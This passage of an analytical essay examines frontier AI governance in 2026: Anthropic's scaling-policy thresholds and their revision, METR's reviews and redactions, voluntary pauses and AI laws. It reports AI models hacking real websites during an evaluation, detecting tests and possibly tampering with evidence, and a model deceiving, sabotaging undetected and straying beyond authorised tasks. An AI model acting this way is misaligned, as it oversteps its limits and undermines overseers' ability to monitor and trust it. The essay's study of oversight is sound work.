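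A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. These statements are compatible because the system card assessed one model and the filing assessed the company's rate of progress. But the drafters of a rule that a court had to apply would need to specify which of the two counted.

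The word "expect" helps with the lag that made bank capital a poor trigger. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement, and a company could also use the word to justify delay, by forecasting that a burst of progress was about to fade.

### Why honest assessors could disagree

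Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period, but the policy also requires a comparison with how fast progress would be now without significant help from AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the rate would be about 1.18, so current progress is 1.6 times as fast as that (1.9 ÷ 1.18). On this strict interpretation, Anthropic would have to improve its models at about 2.4 times the old rate (2 × 1.18) to meet the threshold. An assessor who compared only with the past would have put the odds that November's reading met the threshold at close to even, while one who insisted on both comparisons could reasonably have said it fell well short.

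The period before October 2025 also complicates the baseline. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to a speed-up late that year. If that speed-up had lasted for three generations of models, it would have become the fastest progress without significant help from AI and raised the pace required to meet the threshold. If AI was already helping substantially at the time, progress from that period should not be part of the baseline.

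Assessors also have to choose which models to include. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) points out that someone who looked only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to about 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. Adding other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent rise look steeper than it was, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend could be the better guide.

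Benchmarks can leave doubt about whether a trigger has been met, because most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that this evidence may not apply to messier work. That matters for a threshold about research, because much of research is deciding which question to ask.

The disagreement over whether the threshold had been crossed was not simply between Anthropic and METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from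 her reading of the report and the policy, it looked as if the threshold had been crossed.

These arguments arise because the threshold depends on a counterfactual, the rate that would have occurred without AI. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so even unlimited access to Anthropic's records would leave some room for judgement. A cruder trigger, such as a rise of a set number of index points in six months, would be easier to verify, but it would also fire if Anthropic simply bought more chips. The policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences.

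### What the redactions withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

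The missing material included forecasts of how future models would score, according to Zinner, and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. The forecasts matter most because Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models. It has not said publicly which models these are, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it. Outsiders can see that the company declared the threshold met, but they cannot judge whether it should have done so in August or whether it was overcautious in November.

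Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could accelerate other AI developers. This is a better reason than most, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could bring about what the threshold is meant to warn of. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled everything. But evidence that is too dangerous to publish can still be safe to show to more than one reviewer. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of having the study, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

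Anthropic's rules make a full external review optional when the company's reading is close to the automated-research threshold but still below it, as it is at 1.97. The review is compulsory only if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic considers to be over the threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors, can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, so the gap did no harm on this occasion. It would be better to make the review compulsory at a lower reading, such as 1.5, before the company has a reason to avoid it.

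Employees are another possible check. Anthropic has to show the full risk report to at least 200 of them, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Any of the 200 could have objected that "less than a factor of 2" gave the wrong impression, but there is no public information on whether anyone did.

### Biology, where easy tests and slow trials leave a gap

Biological risk is hard to verify for a different reason. The threshold doesn't depend on a counterfactual rate of progress, and researchers could in principle measure directly whether a model helps people. But Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests and its laboratory trial was inconclusive, so the models have been neither cleared nor shown to be dangerous. Every frontier model may remain in this position for some time.

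A well-run trial can still give an ambiguous result. Suppose 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and 40 attempt it without. Eight succeed in the first group and 4 in the second, so the model seems to raise the success rate from 10 to 20 percent. But with so few people, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The model may be useless, or it may more than triple a novice's chances. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 10 to 20 percent.

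Larger trials take longer, which makes the problem of outdated results worse. If a trial takes nine months and the developer releases a better model every three, the results describe a model that is three releases old. Evidence that the old model was dangerous would still be useful, because a newer model is probably at least as good at helping novices. Slow trials can therefore confirm that a threshold has been crossed, but they can almost never show that the model a company is about to release is below it, because that model may be more dangerous than the one tested.

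Anthropic's other biological threshold, which covers new weapons with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19, would be even harder to test. A model meets it if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy's example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and recruiting 200 such teams for a trial would be impractical. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to follow the main danger more closely. Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to concentrate on substitution for scarce experts, but worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help.

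When neither kind of test is conclusive, the outcome depends on the rule's default. A rule that applies "if a developer finds that a model can help a novice" would leave an ambiguous model unrestricted, perhaps for years. A rule that applies "unless the developer can rule this out" would cover the model immediately, and Anthropic took this approach with Claude Opus 4. But the safeguards may then stay on a harmless model indefinitely, which is easier to accept for classifiers that block a narrow range of requests than for a ban on release.

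Both kinds of test rely on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. But models may recognise tests and act differently in them, and Anthropic accepts in its policy that it can't make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also expects that AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments by the time a model reaches the automated-research threshold. It recommends that assessors across the industry consider at that point whether an AI system has tampered with the evidence. The August report already included a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment, which can be useful criticism but is hardly independent.

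### Safeguards that were missing without anyone noticing

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that traffic from its human-feedback contractors, who are paid to rate a model's answers so that it can learn from the ratings, had run without the ASL-3 classifiers that block help with weapons. The gap lasted eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. The company then revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

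The immediate danger was probably small, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and less likely to include a terrorist. The length of the gap is more worrying. Anthropic disclosed it less than fifteen months after ASL-3 took effect, and for most of that time the company wrongly believed that a required safeguard covered the contractors' traffic. More work on the capability threshold would not have revealed the gap, because Anthropic had correctly decided that the rule applied but had not fully applied it.

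Searching for jailbreaks would not necessarily have found the gap either. Jailbreak testers try to get past the classifiers, normally through the same product that ordinary customers use. To find a missing classifier, someone has to list every route to the model and regularly send a forbidden test request through each one. Averages can also hide the problem. If classifiers block 95 percent of the dangerous requests they screen and 1 percent of traffic bypasses them, they still block about 94 percent overall, even though an attacker who finds the unprotected route faces no classifier.

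Anthropic's own testing had a similar failure. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, prompted by the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed this can rely on noticing when a model misbehaves. He also credits Anthropic for disclosing its mistakes, many of which it did not have to reveal. Under the policy, a risk report must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one, which gives the company a regular occasion to look for them.

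Some of the measures Anthropic plans for the automated-research threshold are easier to check than others. It wants its internal testers to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, and an outsider could compare the two. It also plans to log all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. A reviewer could pick fifty activities at random and check whether the logs include them. The plan for "moonshot" security research is much vaguer, since a project can be complete without making the weights any safer. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

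### Access, independence and the right to publish

In 2026 METR checked Anthropic's work in several ways, with very different levels of access. Its review of the February risk report shows what a careful reader can do without testing a model. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

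Much of the February report relied on material the public could not see, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had shared some of this material in other collaborations, but that METR did not judge whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate.

In September, METR made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic (METR, 2026), and METR added a few tests of its own. A month later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lightweight review of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based only on the company's internal version. The November assessment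 of AI acceleration was much more extensive, with METR staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks.

| Check | What the assessor could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Everything the company had | Anthropic, which must disclose that it made redactions |
| METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Company-supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
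| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |

The report-only review was published without redactions, while the assessment with the best access had most of its best evidence redacted. A reviewer who has seen fewer secrets has fewer to remove, so access and publication have to be judged separately. If an evaluator sees everything but can publish only a conclusion, the public has to trust the evaluator as it had to trust the company, although the evaluator has less reason to mislead.

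The newest arrangement places evaluators inside a company. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR had begun its acceleration assessment in August with about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff, and did not then have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

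METR took no payment for the assessment. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, which is a minor benefit. Dependence on access is a bigger concern, because an evaluator that angers the company may not be invited back. So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It called the February evidence inadequate and thought the August report understated the acceleration. For compulsory reviews, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice. These conditions are sensible, but they don't address the more ordinary problem that people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their views.

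Delay limits all of these checks. METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. If progress is twice as fast as before, sixteen weeks brings about as much of it as seven and a half months used to. Evaluators permanently inside the company could shorten the delay considerably, particularly if they could publish a brief warning before the full report.

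The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because examiners work for a government and a bank cannot send them away, while METR is there by agreement. METR can't order Anthropic to restrict a model or switch a classifier back on, though some laws now strengthen the position of outside auditors. Even legal authority may not be enough, since US bank regulators had it and still didn't act on some failing banks until their last few months.

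## Whether commitments hold when they become costly

After an evaluator establishes that a model has reached a threshold, the developer still has to do what it promised, even though it may lose customers and its lead over rivals by doing so. Economists call one version of this problem time inconsistency, in which the best promise to make is no longer the best one to keep when the time comes.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who set out the idea in 1977, gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there does best to announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But if people build houses there anyway, it does best to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build, and the announcement fails even though nothing unexpected has happened.

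### A developer and its rival

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its model becomes dangerous, and now the model is dangerous. The table gives invented values for what each outcome is worth to the developer, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival pauses too | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 8 | 1 |
| Developer continues | 6 | 3 |

The developer does best to keep its promise to pause if the rival also pauses, but to break it if the rival continues, because pausing alone would give up the developer's lead without making the world much safer.

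Now suppose everyone knows that the rival will continue, and that a believable promise to pause is worth 4 to the developer when it makes it, because the promise attracts safety-minded staff and reassures officials. Promising and then pausing gives the developer 5 in total (4 + 1), which beats never promising (3). But once it has received the 4, breaking the promise gives it 7 (4 + 3). If staff and officials expect this, they won't believe the promise, and the developer gets only 3. It could get 5 if it had a way to make the promise binding.

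This developer would rather pause alongside its rival than race ahead of it, so it would keep its promise if it were sure the rival would pause. If racing ahead of a paused rival were worth 9 instead of 6, only a penalty would make it pause.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and it dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI compared the old and new versions:

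| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Outlined for two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
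| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | A public roadmap of goals that the company grades itself on and that do not bind it |

The new policy also has three commitments that depend on competitors, which Anthropic sets out in an appendix:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
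- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

GovAI points out that Anthropic has reversed its default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

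### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. Its test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. The research organisation RAND, for example, judges that nobody can yet achieve its highest standard of security for model weights. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

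Karnofsky, who wrote the standard account of if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite at Anthropic. He thinks such commitments work best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Building classifiers that block help with weapons was such a target, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without the policy. Protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves was too ambitious. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the present climate, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

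Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so it was not a last-minute attempt to avoid the commitment. But Anthropic's leaders made the change partly because they foresaw having to keep a burdensome promise. A company that plans ahead would do much the same with any time-inconsistent promise, meaning one it has reason to make now but will later have reason to break.

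GovAI's first reaction was rather negative but became more positive on closer reading. It thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. GovAI preferred the last, partly because it had never expected Anthropic to pause. It still sees a loss, because the old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have credibly warned everyone else. A risk report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but defended the release would attract much less attention. GovAI also suggests promises that Anthropic could have kept without much difficulty, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the release of very capable models.

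### How the exception became the rule

In 2024 Anthropic widened its escape clause from extreme emergencies to include cases where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz quotes the clause's conditions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small in such cases. If Anthropic used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

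These conditions were useful because they would have made the clause embarrassing to use. But GovAI notes that a company in this position has a reason to argue that its contribution is small even when it isn't. Under version 3.0, Anthropic isn't committed to pausing even if it passes a threshold before any competitor, unless one of the competitor commitments applies.

Many people outside the company had not expected the policy to be so easy to change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board used the same image to explain what the new version was meant to avoid. Habryka's conversations were private and cannot be checked, but some of the evidence is public. When a critic complained that the policy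 did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports version 3.0 but concedes that much of the first version and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He considers this poor judgement that deserves criticism. He also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who were worried about safety. The policy therefore seems to have brought the kind of early benefit that the promise brings in the payoff example, though nobody has measured it.

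Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but that it should still lose trust. From now on, he would call its policies statements of intent. Chris Painter of METR worries that without a threshold that can trigger a halt in development, danger might rise slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm.

### Whether a costly consequence hides a crossed threshold

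Anthropic argued that the old policy created an incentive not to declare a threshold met, because doing so would have costly consequences. An example with invented numbers shows when such an incentive arises. Suppose a company privately believes that its model has crossed a threshold, and declaring this would trigger a pause costing $3 billion. If the company stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that someone proves it hid the result, which would cost it $5 billion in lost contracts and trust. Silence therefore costs $500 million on average, so the company has a strong incentive not to declare. Declaring would be the better choice financially only if the pause cost less than $500 million or the chance of exposure rose above 60 percent.

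A rule can encourage candour by having milder consequences or by making concealment riskier. Version 3.0 relies more on milder consequences, although staff and outside reviewers who see the full risk reports also make concealment harder.

Later events only partly support this argument. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which under the new policy did not in itself require a pause. This is consistent with the idea that milder consequences make companies more candid. But the consequences were just as mild in August, when Anthropic's public risk report sounded more certain than its private one. Anthropic also made the November declaration in its stock market filing, where it is illegal to mislead investors, rather than in a safety report, so the threat of lawsuits may have encouraged candour more than the rewritten policy did.

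With milder consequences, however, a company could declare a threshold met and then carry on much as before. The public would know more about the danger but might be no better protected from it.

### What followed the November declaration

The policy's measures for the automated-research threshold cover security research, logging, jailbreak testing, alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports, but none of them requires a delay.

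Twenty days after the declaration, however, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. The essay also outlined a possible federal law on frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would delay further if needed. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the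 frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

The delay addresses security and alignment, which are both on the policy's list, so the threshold may have influenced it. But Amodei said the company delayed because it had recently decided to require a higher standard before training its next models, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The policy also does not seem to have required it. The commitment to delay while in the lead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them have catastrophic risk under control. That evidence would be hard to find, since OpenAI admits that Astra sometimes carried out sabotage in tests without being detected.

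The timing also suggests that Amodei's own judgement mattered more than the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress in September, two months before the declaration.

### How much the delays slow things down

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its members now expect that AI will probably be able to fully replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group's model suggests that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

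The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland's median estimate is that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

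Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that AI would go through six more generations once it is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

These forecasts measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but the delay also has other purposes. Six extra weeks of security work could make the next model's weights much harder to steal, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 3 days. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say whether the weights have become harder to steal.

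It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a close race. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have been reacting to other parts of the essay, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, a possibility the announcement doesn't rule out.

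In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. A six-week delay to one stage of training, with research continuing, is probably not enough to show whether he was wrong.

### Published triggers or discretion

OpenAI also held back a model that autumn. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. These problems are outside the three risks OpenAI's framework tracks, so apparently none of its published capability thresholds prompted the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers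 on 17 November.

| Restraint in 2026 | What prompted it | Did a published trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts work with Astra that breaks stricter security rules | A possible Critical rating for cyberattacks | Largely |
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Apparently not |
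| Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher internal standard for security and alignment | Apparently not |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Filters that need to improve | Apparently not |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research | An experiment with a speed limit | No |

Most of this restraint was discretionary. The list of examples is short, covers only two companies, and includes only what they chose to announce or what journalists found out. Published triggers may also have helped indirectly, since a company that has to test its models regularly will have staff and procedures that can find other problems.

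One advantage of discretion was that OpenAI could hold back a deceptive model even though its framework did not cover deception. But an outsider could not have predicted any of the discretionary decisions from a published rule, and either company could reverse them at any time without breaking a promise. The decisions are also weak evidence of what a company would do if restraint delayed it by a year instead of a few weeks.

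### Giving the promise legal force

A legal penalty changes the payoffs directly. In the invented example, a developer whose rival continues gets 3 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A fine worth more than 2 would make pausing the better choice even in that case. Because the law would also apply to the rival, both would probably pause, and the developer would get 8.

Anthropic's proposals suggest that a company may accept a much stricter rule if its rivals must follow it too. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. On its own, Anthropic will wait 14 days, less than a quarter as long. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk.

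Amodei would keep ordinary liability as well, so that a careless company could not defend itself by showing that it had complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but doubts that liability would be enough on its own. Companies don't bear all the losses from a catastrophe, and a court can award damages only if there is still someone to pay them.

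A legislature can be time-inconsistent too, as when the US Congress overrode its own formula for doctors' pay 17 times. National law also applies only within a country's borders. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a country had to pause for longer than its lead, it would face the same choice as the developer in the payoff table.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is loosely an if-then commitment, but it has no threshold, and only the company would verify it.

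### Promises that depend on other companies

If the developer in the payoff table would rather pause alongside its rival than race ahead, it will want to keep a promise to pause if the rival does. Anthropic's competitor commitments follow this logic, but they require a lot of evidence. Suppose a company has four competitors and an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence of adequate safeguards for each. The chance of getting it for all four is 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Whenever the evidence is missing, the commitment to match them does not apply.

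If every company adopts this kind of promise, they may also all wait for one another. The signatories could avoid this by agreeing that the promise takes effect for everyone once a named list of companies has signed, and by giving the same outside evaluators access to each company. Version 3.0 has no such mechanism, and Karnofsky regards its competitor commitments mainly as a signal of intentions.

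Many people inside the companies seem to want something stronger. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to stop first.

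### A treaty with a capability line

Governments could make the same kind of promise to each other. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a conditional treaty under which countries would halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Until then, the treaty would not restrict development.

The treaty's main attraction is that countries could sign it before they know who will be ahead when AI reaches the line that triggers a halt. As with any if-then commitment, a government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by signing. But the temptation to break the treaty would be greatest when the halt took effect, since the country closest to the line would have the most to gain from crossing it. Inspections would therefore have to start on the day the treaty came into force, well before the halt, so that every member could see how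 close the others were to the line.

Under the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing agreement, measures would take effect once a shortage passed a set threshold, unless members voted to stop them. A similar rule would suit an AI treaty, because a single reluctant country could not block a halt by withholding its consent. But the agreement's threshold was too high for the 1979 crisis, and an AI treaty that based its threshold on training compute or a particular test could likewise miss the real danger. So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't oblige either country to stop anything.

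### Asking what one would have promised

Some people suggest that a company that keeps moving its thresholds should ask what it would have promised several years ago, before it knew what it would have to give up to keep the promise, and then act as if it had made that promise. In 2020, for example, a cautious developer might have agreed to pause if an AI appeared to deceive the people training it. Models have since done this in tests, and development has continued.

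The test is a good way for people to notice that they have become used to a danger. But people who imagine an old promise already know what happened next, so they can easily pick a condition that has been met. The old promise might also have been a bad one. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had in mind, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. The company may have made this change because it had learned more, because the change was convenient, or for both reasons.

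Promises that a company wrote down are a safer test. The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 is a revised version of the higher of the two AI-research thresholds in its 2025 policy. According to Karnofsky, people generally took the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point, which he thought would mean pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down just as much. The old policy's escape clause might have released the company, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge publicly how dangerous AI, including its own models, had become and campaign for regulation. Under the 2026 policy, the same declaration required a list of safety projects, and Anthropic separately chose to delay one stage of training by at least six weeks.

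## AI laws with thresholds and powers to stop a system

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the promise itself. Laws are much harder for a company to change, and the EU and three US states have now passed some for developers of the most capable models. So far these laws mostly require companies to plan, test and report. In the United States and Britain, the power to halt a dangerous model quickly exists only in proposals or in older laws with other purposes.

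### What the enacted laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer within the law | Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
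| Who chooses the safeguards | The company, but the Commission can find them inadequate | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | The legislature |
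| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU's presumption, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users, which partly makes up for the weaknesses of compute as an indicator. The California and New York laws have no such provision, so they don't cover a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if its test results are alarming.

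The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't list the safeguards. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it have to define levels of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and describe the safeguards for each level. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Every signatory has to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. This means a signatory can't omit cyberattacks the way Anthropic's 2026 policy does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

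California leaves more to the company. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it protects the weights, but the law doesn't specify the thresholds, responses or protections. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its framework. The company can rewrite the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allowed.

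In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have gone further than California's law by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

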